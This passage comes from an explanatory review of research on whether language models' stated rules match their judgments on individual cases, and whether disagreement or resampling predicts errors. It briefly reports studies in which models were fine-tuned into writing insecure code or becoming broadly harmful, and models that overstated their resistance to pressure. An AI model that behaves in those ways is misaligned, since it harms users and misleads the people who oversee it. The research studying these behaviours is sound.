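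On the three rules that each model applied best, GPT-4 labelled 100% of ordinary lists and 93% of awkward ones correctly, and stated the rule correctly 72% of the time. GPT-3 labelled 99% and 90% correctly, but stated the rule correctly only 7% of the time. The researchers then trained GPT-3 until it labelled both kinds of list with more than 90% accuracy on ten rules, but it stated none of those rules correctly in 200 attempts. After further training on correct explanations of other rules, its accuracy at stating the rule was still zero on seven of the ten.

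GPT-3's failures show that a model can label cases accurately and still fail to state the rule accurately. GPT-4's successes are harder to interpret because the labelled examples were in the prompt. GPT-4 could have worked out the rule by reading them, as any outsider could, without knowing how it produced its own labels.

Betley and colleagues (2025) removed the examples from the prompt. According to Song and colleagues, Betley's team fine-tuned models (trained them further on a small set of examples) to behave in a certain way, such as writing insecure code. The models could then describe the behaviour in sentences like "The code I write is insecure". Song and colleagues suggest the less impressive explanation that the original training text may already have linked unsafe code with descriptions of writing it.

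Later experiments reproduced the effect. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) reports that training one very small add-on to the weights is enough to produce it, and that adding a single vector to the model's activations recovers the whole behavioural effect. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 models on data that made them broadly harmful, then on data that reversed the change. The models rated themselves as more harmful in the harmful state than before or after it.

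In each of these experiments, training had just installed one conspicuous habit. Ordinary behaviour is a harder test, and models did much worse on it in *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026). Blandfort and Pawar measured how often 12 models did things like abandoning a correct answer under pressure, and how this varied between situations, then asked the models to predict their own rates. The correlation between prediction and behaviour averaged 0.04. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, predicted that it would give in to pressure 0% of the time in every subject.

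Showing models the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24, but asking them what "capable AI agents in general" would do with the same questions gave 0.28, so the models seemed to be drawing on a general picture of AI assistants. Naming the model mainly made the answers more flattering. Fine-tuning models on records of their own behaviour improved some predictions, but it also changed the behaviour, so the predictions partly described the model before fine-tuning. *Looking Inward* (2024), an earlier study of trained self-prediction, found that models had no advantage in predicting their own tendency to be swayed by hints.

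A model can apparently name one strong new habit without being able to say how its usual behaviour varies. This limitation matters less when the stated rule is about something other than the model. For example, anyone can check whether "the digits must add up to a multiple of 9" is true without knowing how the model judges divisibility.

### Two explanations for the same answers

When a model judges a set of cases correctly but states a bad rule, its judgments may rest on sound knowledge that it can't put into words, like a native speaker's knowledge of grammar. They may also rest on a shortcut that happens to work on these cases. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) suggests that models that had learned to classify objects as well as people do might be using either rough heuristics or logical rules that they cannot articulate.

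Some knowledge seems hard to put into words. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) had one model label texts by a criterion, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise. A second model saw the labelled texts and wrote down the rule it inferred. The researchers then used that rule to label new texts and compared the results with labels from the original instructions. They tested 1,270 criteria with models of different sizes. For 321 criteria, the two sets of labels matched about as closely as they did for simple rules that a program can check. For another 884, the match was still improving with more capable models. For the remaining 65, it levelled off below that standard, and none reached it even with GPT-5.6, which is far more capable than the models in the main experiment.

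The 65 criteria mostly concern social groups and identity, such as a community's in-jokes. Spangher and colleagues suspect that the models lack knowledge of these concepts, not just the words to describe them. People often agree with each other on such criteria, so the concepts are not hopelessly vague, and adding examples to the instructions barely helped. Models labelled texts by these criteria as reliably as by the others, but this is weak evidence of knowledge because a model can make the same errors consistently.

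### Cases that separate rival rules

A case on which the rival rules imply different verdicts helps distinguish sound knowledge from a shortcut. More cases of the same kind don't help if both rules give the same verdicts on them.

The earlier mistaken rule for divisibility by 9, that the digits must add up to exactly 9, gives the correct answer for 27, 54 and 72, so right answers there don't show which rule the model's judgments follow. The two rules give different answers for 5,274, 6,858 and 8,937, which are divisible by 9 but have digits that add up to 18 or 27. If a model states the mistaken rule but judges all three correctly, its judgments follow something more accurate than the rule it states. If it calls all three indivisible, the mistaken rule describes its judgments well. The test also needs numbers that are indivisible under both rules, because otherwise a model that always answers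 "divisible" would pass.

A few separating cases can be strong evidence. Suppose a model that follows either rule slips on a share $e$ of cases, and the slips are independent. If its judgments match the correct rule on all $k$ separating cases, that result is

$$\left(\frac{1-e}{e}\right)^k$$

times as likely under the correct rule as under the mistaken one. With $e = 0.1$ and $k = 3$, the ratio is 729. Slips on similar questions tend to coincide, so the real figure would be lower, and cases that differ in other ways are worth more than near copies.

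*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) describes an experiment of this kind on 79 small language models trained to turn English statements into questions. To turn "the dog is sleeping" into "is the dog sleeping?", a model could move either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. Both rules gave the correct question for every training sentence, so the perfect scores of all 79 models on those sentences didn't show which rule each had learned. The rules give different results for "the dog that has barked is sleeping", where the first-auxiliary rule moves "has" to the front but the correct question begins with "is". On sentences like this, the models split into two groups, one following each rule.

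The ConceptARC puzzles contain some separating cases by accident, and Beger and colleagues publish enough detail to count them for o3 in the text version. The model stated the intended rule on about 275 puzzles and got the grid right on 264 of them (96%). On about 137 puzzles, it stated a rule that fitted the demonstrations but wasn't the intended one, and it got only 76 of those grids right (55%). Harder puzzles may both invite shortcuts and cause other mistakes, which would explain part of the gap. But o3's grids matched its stated rules 98% of the time, so most of the 61 failures must come from applying a rule that didn't work on the new grid. For these puzzles, at least, the bad rule usually described the shortcut o3 used.

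Changing the surface of a problem can rule out many shortcuts at once. Beger and colleagues replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "?" and "&" in the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, the benchmark on which ConceptARC is modelled. This leaves the intended rules intact but removes any pattern in the size or order of the digits. In two runs, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 77 and 81% to 63 and 67%. Either reliance on digit patterns or familiarity with puzzles written in digits could explain the fall. To tell these apart, one could keep the digits and shuffle which colour each one stands for.

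Separating cases can eliminate a rival rule only if somebody has thought of that rule. In another ConceptARC puzzle, Claude was supposed to find the shape at the bottom of a stack but instead chose the colour that filled the smallest share of its surrounding rectangle. That rule would have given the right answer on every test grid supplied with the puzzle. No finite set of cases can eliminate every rival. As Sherburn and colleagues point out, a model that seems to look for the word "lizard" could be looking for either "lizard" or "zyrpluk", a word they made up, and no ordinary list would show the difference.

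## Whether disagreements predict errors

People can find disagreements without an answer key, but this is only worthwhile if it helps them find errors. It could help in three ways. Models whose rules and judgments conflict more often might also be wrong more often, which would help people choose between models. A single model might do worse on concepts with more disagreement, which would show people which topics to check. Within a single concept, the model might be wrong in the cases where its rule and judgment conflict, which would show people which answers to re-examine.

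Evidence for one of these claims does not support the others. In this invented example, two models each give 100 rule-implied verdicts and 100 case judgments on yes-or-no questions.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements | 5 | 20 |
| Wrong case judgments among the disagreements | 4 (80%) | 12 (60%) |
| Wrong case judgments among the agreements | 38 (40%) | 4 (5%) |
| All wrong case judgments | 42 | 16 |

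For both models, a case judgment is much more likely to be wrong when it conflicts with the model's stated rules. But these conflicts occur only a quarter as often in model A as in model B, even though model A makes more than twice as many mistakes, because the same misunderstandings affect both its rules and its case judgments. Comparing the two models by how often they have conflicts would therefore favor the less accurate one.

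When a model's rule and its case judgment conflict on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is wrong. Conflicting pairs therefore contain more wrong answers on average than agreeing pairs, as long as fewer than half of the agreeing pairs are wrong. But the extra wrong answers could all be rules. Suppose that in 100 pairs, the rule and the case judgment are both wrong in 9, only the case judgment is wrong in 1, and only the rule is wrong in 21. The case judgment is then wrong in 1 of the 22 disagreements (5%) and in 9 of the 78 agreements (12%). Testing whether real models behave like this requires marking their answers right or wrong.

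### Twelve tests of consistency

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* is the largest study of differences between models and between concepts. Mancoridis and Hitzig took questions from five benchmarks, covering general reasoning, medicine, finance and professional work, and prompted each model to name the concept behind each question. This produced 491 concepts. They then measured *generator-evaluator consistency*, which is how often a model classifies its own output as having the property the prompt requested.

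The 12 tests fall into three families: altered multiple-choice questions, explanations (rationale tests), and examples and properties (ontological tests). The table shows average scores for the medical concepts studied most closely. A score of 0 is equivalent to guessing, 1 is perfect consistency, and a negative score is worse than guessing.

| Family | What the model writes | What counts as consistent | Average score |
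|---|---|---|---|
| Altered questions | A question whose answer is now "none of the above" | Choosing that option | 0.47 |
| | A question whose answer is now the option before the original one | Choosing that option | 0.61 |
| Explanations | A right answer with a sound explanation | "Yes, both are correct" | 0.78 |
| | A right answer with a flawed explanation | "Yes, the explanation is wrong" | 0.72 |
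| | A wrong answer with a flawed explanation | "Yes, both are wrong" | 0.70 |
| | A right answer with an incomplete explanation | "Yes, it is incomplete" | −0.11 |
| Examples and properties | A valid example | "Yes, it is valid" | 0.94 |
| | An invalid example | "Yes, it is invalid" | 0.71 |
| | An example with attributes that all hold | "Yes, they all hold" | 0.71 |
| | An example with an attribute that does not hold | "Yes, at least one fails" | 0.91 |
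| | A list of examples | "Yes, all are valid" | 0.71 |
| | A list of properties the concept reliably has | "Yes, it has them" | 0.78 |

None of these tests compares a stated rule with a case judgment. The last one comes closest because the model lists general properties, but the model then judges the list, not a case. A low score can also mean the model failed at the writing task. For example, a model that tries to write a flawed explanation and accidentally writes a sound one will seem inconsistent when it correctly approves the result.

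The tests also can't show whether inconsistency correlates with wrong answers to the original multiple-choice questions, because Mancoridis and Hitzig left the questions a model got wrong out of its consistency score.

### More consistent models, more clinical mistakes

To compare consistency with errors, Mancoridis and Hitzig used a collection of medical mistakes from *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (Proniakin, Fajardo and colleagues, 2025). In that study, one language model played a patient, another played a doctor, and two more looked for the doctor's mistakes. A model then turned each of the 7,010 mistakes into a short patient message that might provoke the same mistake again. GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated 3,390 of the mistakes. Medical experts checked 299 of these and confirmed 215, including four duplicates. Twelve models then answered the confirmed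 messages. GPT-5.2 avoided the mistake most often, 53% of the time, and Mistral Large least often, 13% of the time.

Some of these mistakes are bad advice rather than false statements. In one case, a patient's seizures had increased from once a month to once or twice a week, and the model advised contacting a neurologist "today or tomorrow". The experts counted this as a mistake because the patient needed to speak to a neurologist that day or go to an emergency department.

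Mancoridis and Hitzig sorted the mistakes by 49 medical concepts, such as seizures, bleeding risk and triage. For each pair of model and concept, let $q$ be the share of mistakes that the model is expected to reproduce, $A$ its accuracy on medical exam questions about the concept, and $C$ its average score on the 12 consistency tests. They fitted the equation

$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 A + \beta_2 C,$$

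in which the left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of reproducing a mistake. If $\beta_2$ is positive, more consistent models reproduce more mistakes than less consistent ones with the same exam accuracy.

| Analysis | $\beta_2$ | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs, allowing for similarities within a concept | 1.116 | 0.224 | below 0.000001 |
| All pairs, allowing for similarities within a concept and within a model | 1.116 | 0.533 | 0.036 |
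| Comparing concepts within each model | 0.147 | 0.334 | 0.66 |

A coefficient of 1.116 is moderately large. If a model reproduced 70% of the mistakes about a concept, a consistency score one standard deviation (0.21) higher would be associated with reproducing about 75%. Mancoridis and Hitzig call this association the consistency dilemma because people who build automated systems want models to be consistent when checking their own work.

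The analysis has 440 pairs of model and concept, but that number overstates the evidence. If one model is both unusually consistent and unusually prone to mistakes, all of its pairs will show the same pattern, so the effective sample size for comparing models is little more than the number of models. This is why the p-value rises so much between the first two rows. The tests covered ten models, but an appendix explains that Gemini 3 Pro had to be left out, and 440 pairs across 49 concepts amount to about nine models. The published p-value of 0.036 uses the normal distribution, which makes it too small for so few models. The usual correction (a *t* distribution with one fewer degree of freedom than there are models) gives about 0.07. Several of the models also come from the same company, so the number of independent models may be lower than nine.

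The choice of mistakes could also have influenced the result. The collection includes only items that GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro got wrong, so both models probably do worse on it than they would on an unfiltered set. If either model is unusually consistent, this filtering would strengthen the association.

### Why the comparison within models found nothing

The result between models is relevant to choosing a model, but finding the weak topics of a model already in use requires the comparison within models. That comparison showed no detectable relationship between consistency and the rate at which models reproduce mistakes. The 95% interval for the coefficient is about −0.51 to 0.80. For a model that reproduces 70% of the mistakes, this means that a consistency score one standard deviation higher could correspond to a rate between 68% and 73%.

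The consistency scores are too noisy for this result to rule out a large effect. The published standard deviations fit a single result per test for each model and concept, so each score is an average of about 12 results. If these results were independent, chance would give the scores a standard deviation of about 0.19, and the actual figure is 0.21. So most of the variation in the scores seems to be chance, and random error in a predictor pulls its coefficient towards zero. The mistake rates are noisy as well. When a mistake with several labels is divided between those labels, half of the rates are based on fewer than two mistakes. The analysis could easily have missed a real relationship within models.

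### What a high consistency score may measure

"Yes" is the consistent answer in all ten yes-or-no tests. A model that always said yes and guessed on the two multiple-choice tests would score about 0.83, well above the average of 0.66. If the same tendency made it agree with whatever a patient suggested, for example that chest tightness is just anxiety, it would also make more clinical mistakes. Consistency and mistakes would then rise together for a reason unrelated to medical concepts. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they have not separated consistency from a tendency to say yes.

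The tests offer some protection against a model that approves of everything, because in five of the ten, "yes" means finding a fault. But they don't protect against a model that tends to answer "yes" regardless of the question. Reversing half of the questions, so that "no" became the consistent answer, would show how much of the score comes from this tendency.

The result also depends heavily on the test with incomplete explanations. Without it, the coefficient falls from 1.116 to 0.617, and the p-value that allows for similarities within models rises to 0.236. Removing any one of three other tests also raises this p-value above 0.05, but changes the coefficient much less.

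Mancoridis and Hitzig see a parallel between this test and the clinical mistakes, because a model that endorses an incomplete explanation may also leave out a warning that a patient needs. But the models that recognised more of their incomplete explanations apparently reproduced more mistakes. A model is consistent on this test when it recognises that its explanation is incomplete, and dropping the test weakens the positive association between consistency and reproduced mistakes.

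One possible reason is that a thorough model has trouble writing a bad explanation. In the paper's example of an inconsistent answer, GPT-5 had to write an incomplete explanation of why a 13-year-old's knee pain was osteochondritis dissecans, a disorder of the bone beneath the cartilage. Its explanation left out the imaging result but included the sports injury, the symptoms and the location of the damage. GPT-5 then answered that the explanation was not incomplete, which is arguably correct.

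Another explanation is that a knowledgeable model fills gaps without noticing them. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) describes this happening with altered definitions. One definition of "conversational" omitted that the interaction is between the user and the system, and every model tested accepted it. Both reasoning models accepted 78 altered definitions that at least one model without reasoning correctly rejected. Either explanation would make stronger models look less consistent on this test, and stronger models should also make fewer clinical mistakes. Exam accuracy was meant to control for medical knowledge, but it averaged 90%, which leaves little room to distinguish good models from better ones.

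Individual models' scores show that consistency and mistakes are only loosely connected. On the full set of concepts, GPT-4o recognised all of its deliberately flawed explanations of right answers, while GPT-5 recognised 47%. But GPT-4o avoided 15% of the clinical mistakes and GPT-5 avoided 44%, as the consistency dilemma would predict. Mistral Large does not fit this pattern, because it avoided the fewest mistakes but scored below average on five of the six tests with examples and properties, and recognised only 28% of its own invalid examples.

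### Consistent forecasts and accurate forecasts

In forecasting, more consistent models have also been more accurate. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, asked models for the probabilities of future events and checked the answers against ten rules of logic and probability. For instance, the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 1. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). More consistent forecasters had better Brier scores, with a correlation above 0.9 for some of the rules.

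Other rules did little to predict errors. The choice of rule can matter because some uninformative forecasts satisfy one rule but fail another. For example, a forecaster that gives every event a probability of 50% always satisfies the rule about opposites. It fails a rule about conditional probability, which requires the chance of $P$ times the chance of $Q$ given $P$ to equal the chance of both. The product is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, but the forecaster puts the chance of both at 0.5.

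Even if disagreements correlate strongly with errors, making a model more consistent may not make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusted its answers to related questions until they were consistent. Its answers became more consistent under the rules used for the adjustment but not under other rules, and its forecasts were no more accurate.

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) found much the same with a newer system based on GPT-5.1. Moving its forecasts to the nearest consistent set of probabilities removed every violation but improved the Brier score by only 2.8%. Asking a language model to reconcile the forecasts without special training also removed every violation but made the Brier score 4% worse. Combining ten separate runs on each question removed only about half of the inconsistency but improved the score by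 6.6%. The best method, a model trained to reconcile the forecasts by reading the reasoning behind them, improved the score by 9.3%. Without that reasoning, the improvement was only 2.7%.

A conflict between two forecasts can be a good reason to re-examine them, but forcing them to agree does little by itself to make them more accurate. The forecasting results also mean that the clinical finding doesn't hold for consistent models in general. The two studies used different tests of consistency and measured different kinds of error, and whether consistency goes with more or fewer errors seems to depend on both.

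### Agents that take different routes

The best evidence about individual questions comes from *resampling consistency*, how often a model gives the same answer when asked the same question again. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) gave four models 200 questions that each required information from more than one document. The models worked as agents, choosing at each step whether to search for documents, read them or give a final answer. Each model attempted each question ten times, for 8,000 runs in total.

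Mehta counted how many different sequences of steps models used on the same question. The models were right much more often on questions where they used one or two sequences than on those where they used four or more.

| Model | Correct with one or two routes (%) | Correct with four or more routes (%) | Correlation between routes and accuracy, controlling for difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5 | 41.2 | −0.49 |
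| GPT-5 | 85.9 | 53.1 | −0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4 | 60.3 | 0.01 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.3 | 64.7 | −0.16 |

Question difficulty could explain this pattern, since hard questions may lead a model both to try different routes and to give wrong answers. Mehta controlled for difficulty, measured by how often the four models got a question right. The relationship weakened but remained statistically significant for three models, and it disappeared for Claude. This control may be too strict, because each model's own results make up a quarter of the difficulty measure, so it removes some of the differences it should preserve.

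How much it matters to control for question difficulty depends on the purpose. If variation between runs only identifies hard questions, someone can still use it to choose which answers to check, but they could get the same information from another measure of difficulty, such as how other models do on the same question.

Measures of consistency scored between 0.62 and 0.78 at detecting wrong answers, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In a separate comparison on 100 questions, they scored between 0.65 and 0.74 for three of the models, while the models' own confidence ratings scored between 0.48 and 0.55. Three models were right 87 to 88% of the time when three runs gave the same answer, which was 6 to 14 percentage points above their usual accuracy. The runs agreed on 54 to 62% of questions. Variation in Gemini's steps was the best predictor of its errors, but its accuracy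 was only about one point higher when its runs gave the same answer, so variation in a model's steps and variation in its answers can give different information.

The most consistent answers were sometimes wrong. On 5.5 to 10% of questions, depending on the model, the model took only one or two routes and its most common answer was wrong. These cases were concentrated among the hardest questions, where models took one or two routes in 61 model-question pairs and automatic marking found 52 of the answers wrong. About 30% of those 52 were correct answers in slightly different words, such as "Pasek and Paul" for "Pasek & Paul", but the rest were errors.

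### Errors that never vary

Self-consistent errors, which a model repeats every time, seem to make up a larger share of all errors as models improve. Tan and colleagues counted them in models of different sizes on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions. The table shows the results for the smallest and largest model in each family.

| Model | Self-consistent errors | Errors that vary | Self-consistent share of errors |
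|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 1,124 | 23,560 | 5% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 3,819 | 8,165 | 32% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 2,303 | 31,076 | 7% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters | 4,824 | 11,796 | 29% |

The larger models made far fewer errors overall but a larger number of self-consistent errors, but that number peaked at 8 billion parameters for Llama and 7 billion for Qwen. A method that relies on variation between samples will therefore miss a much larger share of the biggest models' errors than of the smaller models' errors. These models are all from 2024, and newer ones may not follow the same trend.

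Using the model's activations helps detect self-consistent errors, but only partly. Tan and colleagues trained a small classifier, called a probe, to recognise errors from a model's activations. On the scale from 0.5 to 1, it scored between 0.86 and 0.96 on errors that varied and between 0.75 and 0.86 on self-consistent ones. Adding the activations of a second model as it read the same answer raised the scores on self-consistent errors to between 0.81 and 0.93. They tested the detectors only on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, so they did not measure whether detection itself gets harder as models grow.

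A second model helps because it rarely makes the same self-consistent error. Between 5 and 29% of one Qwen model's self-consistent errors also appeared in another model, depending on the other model and the data set. This overlap is a stricter measure than the error correlations between models described earlier, because an error counted as shared only if the second model gave the same wrong answer in every sample.

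Two of the published examples show where a stated rule might help reveal an error and where it could not. One model always answered that the moon is new when the earth is between the moon and the sun, but the moon is then full. Someone could ask the model separately which arrangement of the sun, earth and moon produces each phase, and a correct reply would conflict with its answer. In the other example, a model always named aluminium as the lightest widely used structural metal, when the answer is magnesium. That is a single fact, so there is no useful rule to ask for.

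Changing the prompt exposes some errors that repeating it does not. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) tested 16 older open-weight models on eight benchmarks of factual knowledge while varying prompt details such as the order of the answer options. On medical questions from the Med-HALT benchmark, Llama2-13B-Chat was right about 35% of the time whatever the order, but it changed its answer at least once on 61% of the questions. Llama3-8B-Instruct was just as accurate but changed its answer on only 31%.

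The kind of error also varied between benchmarks. Many errors on Med-HALT changed with the prompt, while most errors on TruthfulQA, which asks about common myths and misconceptions, stayed the same.

Ganesh and colleagues then examined four methods for detecting false answers and concluded that they detect consistency, not correctness. They tested each method on each of three benchmarks, checking whether average scores across the 16 models differed between right and wrong answers, and between stable and unstable ones. At the usual 5% threshold, differences were significant in 6 of 12 tests for correctness and 11 of 12 for consistency. These results support the weaker conclusion that the methods follow consistency more closely than correctness. None of the methods reliably separated right from wrong answers on TruthfulQA, where a model's mistakes are often stable.

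### The comparison that is still missing

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of whether conflicts between a model's stated rules and its case judgments predict which judgments are wrong. Such a test needs correct answers for the cases. It must also include both the cases where the rule and the judgment agree and those where they conflict, whether or not the stated rule is right.

The closest studies don't fully test whether these disagreements predict errors. The potemkin benchmark excluded incorrect definitions, and in the text version of the ConceptARC study, the models' answers rarely conflicted with their stated rules, which leaves few disagreements to analyse. The agent study has a suitable design, with marked answers and a control for difficulty, but it compares a model's multiple answers to the same question rather than its stated rules with its case judgments.

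No published figure shows how much more often a case judgment is wrong when it conflicts with the stated rule than when it agrees. It is also unknown whether concepts with higher disagreement rates have higher error rates, or whether the models with the most conflicts between rules and cases make the most errors.

Resampling, or asking the model the same question several times, is the obvious alternative because it needs no rule and no derivation. If conflicts between rules and case judgments mostly occur on questions where the model's answers already vary, resampling would find the same errors with less work. Comparing judgments with a rule would be most valuable for errors the model makes consistently, but these may also be the hardest to catch this way. A misconception strong enough to produce the same wrong judgment 15 times could easily produce a matching wrong rule.

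## Which answer to trust when the two conflict

A model may state that birds fly and, when asked separately, judge that a penguin can't. Both answers are right, so it is worth checking whether two answers really conflict before asking which to trust.

### When both answers can be right

"Birds fly" is a default rule, which means it supports a conclusion about a particular bird unless something else we know about that bird counts against it. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Kirkpatrick and Sterken, 2025) gives the example of a bird called Tweety. If birds fly and Tweety is a bird, it is reasonable to conclude that Tweety flies. If we then learn that Tweety is a penguin and that penguins don't fly, we should withdraw that conclusion, because a default about a narrow kind overrides a default about a broader kind that contains it. A strict rule, such as "*all* birds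 fly", would instead imply that Tweety flies whatever else we learn.

Some defaults cancel each other out. Suppose Quakers are usually pacifists, Republicans usually are not, and Richard Nixon is both a Quaker and a Republican. Neither group contains the other, so neither default overrides the other, and together they don't imply anything about whether Nixon is a pacifist. If a model's stated rules include both defaults, no answer to that question can conflict with them.

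An evaluator can't refute a default rule by counting exceptions, because adding the word "most" doesn't turn a default into a strict rule. "Ducks lay eggs" is true, although male ducks never do. Kirkpatrick and Sterken point out that "Canadians are right-handed" is false as a generalisation about Canadians, even though most Canadians are right-handed.

Vague words cause a different kind of false conflict. Suppose a model states that an illness is chronic if it lasts a long time, then judges that an eight-week cough is not chronic. An evaluator who thinks eight weeks is a long time will record a disagreement, but the evaluator supplied that boundary. If the model's rule had been "more than three months", it would have settled the case.

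Rules also often leave out the conditions under which they hold. For example, the rule that water boils at 100 °C is true at sea-level air pressure, but at an altitude of 3,000 metres water boils at about 90 °C. The angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees on a flat surface, but a triangle drawn on a globe can have three right angles. The apparent conflict disappears once the rule includes its conditions. It is best to ask the model for these conditions before mentioning the case, because a model that has seen the conflict could invent an exception to explain it away.

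### How models treat exceptions

Early tests suggested that models confuse default rules with strict ones. In *Are LLMs classical or nonmonotonic reasoners?*, Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2024) mentioned an exception to generalisations that seven open-weight models had accepted, then asked the models again whether each generalisation was true. People still accept "birds fly" after hearing about penguins, but all seven models accepted the generalisations significantly less often, and four rejected every abstract one, such as "birds have property P". These results contradict the paper's abstract, which describes the models' response to exceptions as human-like.

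The models also changed their answers when they had no reason to. They accepted generalisations less often after seeing a supporting example, such as "owls fly", or an irrelevant remark, such as one about cutting grass with hoes. After irrelevant remarks, four of the seven models accepted fewer than half of the everyday generalisations they had accepted before. So the exceptions can't explain the whole change. Perhaps the models treated a repeated question as a hint that their first answer was wrong.

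Kirkpatrick and Sterken tested 28 models from 2023 and 2024 on 20 patterns of default reasoning. The best two, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered about 96% of the uncontroversial questions correctly. But most models failed to distinguish what is reasonable to infer from what strictly follows. The table shows how often the 28 models answered yes to three versions of a question. The middle figure is calculated from the published accuracy.

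| Premises | Question | Correct answer | Answered yes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats are cute; Chuck is a cat | Can we defeasibly infer that Chuck is cute? | Yes | 80.5 |
| Cats are cute; Chuck is a cat | Does it deductively follow that Chuck is cute? | No | 74.9 |
| All cats are cute; Chuck is a cat | Does it deductively follow that Chuck is cute? | Yes | 74.8 |

On average, adding the word "all" made no difference, so asking such models for a rule "without exceptions" may not produce a strict rule. Reasoning in writing often lowered accuracy. Among models that scored above 75% without it, accuracy fell by an average of 11 percentage points, and some of the written reasoning treated exceptions as counterexamples.

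Newer models seem to judge generalisations more as people do. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (Abassy, Feng and colleagues, 2026) asked twelve models, including two recent reasoning models, how acceptable they found various generalisations. Their answers depended most on whether they judged the statement factually true, but also on how common the property is and how well it distinguishes the group. Most of the larger models rejected "Canadians are right-handed", as people do. However, when smaller models explained their rejections, they often objected that the generalisation covered too many members of the group, so some may still expect a default to hold without exception.

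Accepting a default is easier than applying a rule with several layers of exceptions. *RuleWeaver* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a refund policy that lets customers return items within seven days, but not opened items, unless the item is defective. The paper's benchmark tests 11 models on 96 scenarios, each needing five rules from a list of 200. Rules with exceptions had the lowest score of the six rule types, 34.6%, compared with 42.7% for the highest.

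This eight-point difference is small, and models scored low on every type. A model also lost credit if it never found the relevant rule among the 200, so the scores don't measure only how well it handles exceptions. The researchers turned off reasoning where they could, which probably lowered the scores. Still, if a model has to work out what its own rule implies for an exceptional case, that step is a likely place for an error.

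### What people do when a choice breaks their own rule

People also accept general principles and then make choices that break them. Economists have studied this using *axioms* of choice, basic principles that many theorists think any rational decision should satisfy. One is transitivity: if you prefer A to B and B to C, you should prefer A to C. Another is the independence of irrelevant alternatives: if you would choose the apple when offered an apple, a pear and a plum, you should also choose it when offered only the apple and the pear.

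In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) tested six axioms on 110 people, mostly students. Participants first decided whether each axiom should make a choice for them, with real money at stake. They also considered the opposite of each axiom, such as a rule that prefers C to A in the transitivity example. About 85% selected each axiom, and about 10% selected its opposite.

The participants then chose between lotteries that the researchers had picked because people often break the axioms when choosing between them. Selecting an axiom did not predict following it. Those who had selected an axiom broke it 30% of the time, and those who had not selected it broke it 24% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance.

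Finally, participants saw each rule they had selected beside the choices that broke it. They could change the choices, give up the rule, do both or change nothing. The table also includes a 500-person online experiment on the independence axiom, described below.

| Rule the person had selected and broken | Number of conflicts | Changed the choice to fit (%) | Gave up the rule (%) | Left both alone (%) | Other (%) |
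|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the six axioms | 468 | 47 | 13 | 37 | 3 |
| Any of their opposites | 124 | 20 | 35 | 33 | 11 |
| Independence, laboratory | 96 | 34 | 16 | 47 | 3 |
| Opposite of independence, laboratory | 29 | 24 | 28 | 38 | 10 |
| Independence, online | 471 | 31 | 24 | 40 | 5 |
| Opposite of independence, online | 216 | 31 | 22 | 41 | 6 |

When people in the laboratory resolved a conflict, they kept the rule 79% of the time if it was an axiom, but only 36% of the time if it was one of the opposites. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations of the axioms are mistakes by people's own standards. They suggest that people left some conflicts alone because revising takes effort. In a version of the experiment with more conflicts to review, people left 33% of the first ones unresolved and 65% of the last.

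The online results suggest that not every revision is a correction. People changed their choices to fit the independence axiom no more often than they changed them to fit its opposite. Some may have deferred to whichever rule was on the screen. People who scored below average on a test of careful thinking were about twice as likely to change their choices as to give up the axiom, while those who scored above average did each about equally often.

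*Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) reanalysed the original laboratory data one axiom at a time. People revised their choices to fit the axiom significantly more often than to fit its opposite for only two of the six axioms, transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. For some of the other four, there may have been too little data to detect a difference. For example, people corrected 79% of their violations of the consistency axiom (making the same choice when the same options return), but there were only seven violations of its opposite for comparison.

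Bayle and colleagues then repeated the experiment online with 451 people, testing only the independence of irrelevant alternatives. They again found more revisions in favour of the axiom, but the rates were much lower. On average, people corrected 21% of their violations of the axiom and 7% of their violations of its opposite. Of the participants, 78% selected the axiom and 51% selected its opposite. At least 29% therefore selected both, so agreeing with a rule can be weak evidence that someone has understood it.

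### Reasons to keep the choice

Some people keep breaking an axiom after hearing the case for it. The best-known example involves the independence axiom, under which a preference between two gambles should not change when the same third gamble is mixed into both. Offered either $1 million for certain or a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing, many people take the certain million. Many of them then break the axiom by choosing a 10% chance of $5 million over an 11% chance of $1 million.

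These two choices break the axiom. Both options in the first problem include an 89% chance of $1 million. Replacing that $1 million with nothing in both options gives the second problem, so under the axiom the preference should stay the same. But someone might reply that certainty is valuable in itself, or that they would bitterly regret losing a guaranteed million.

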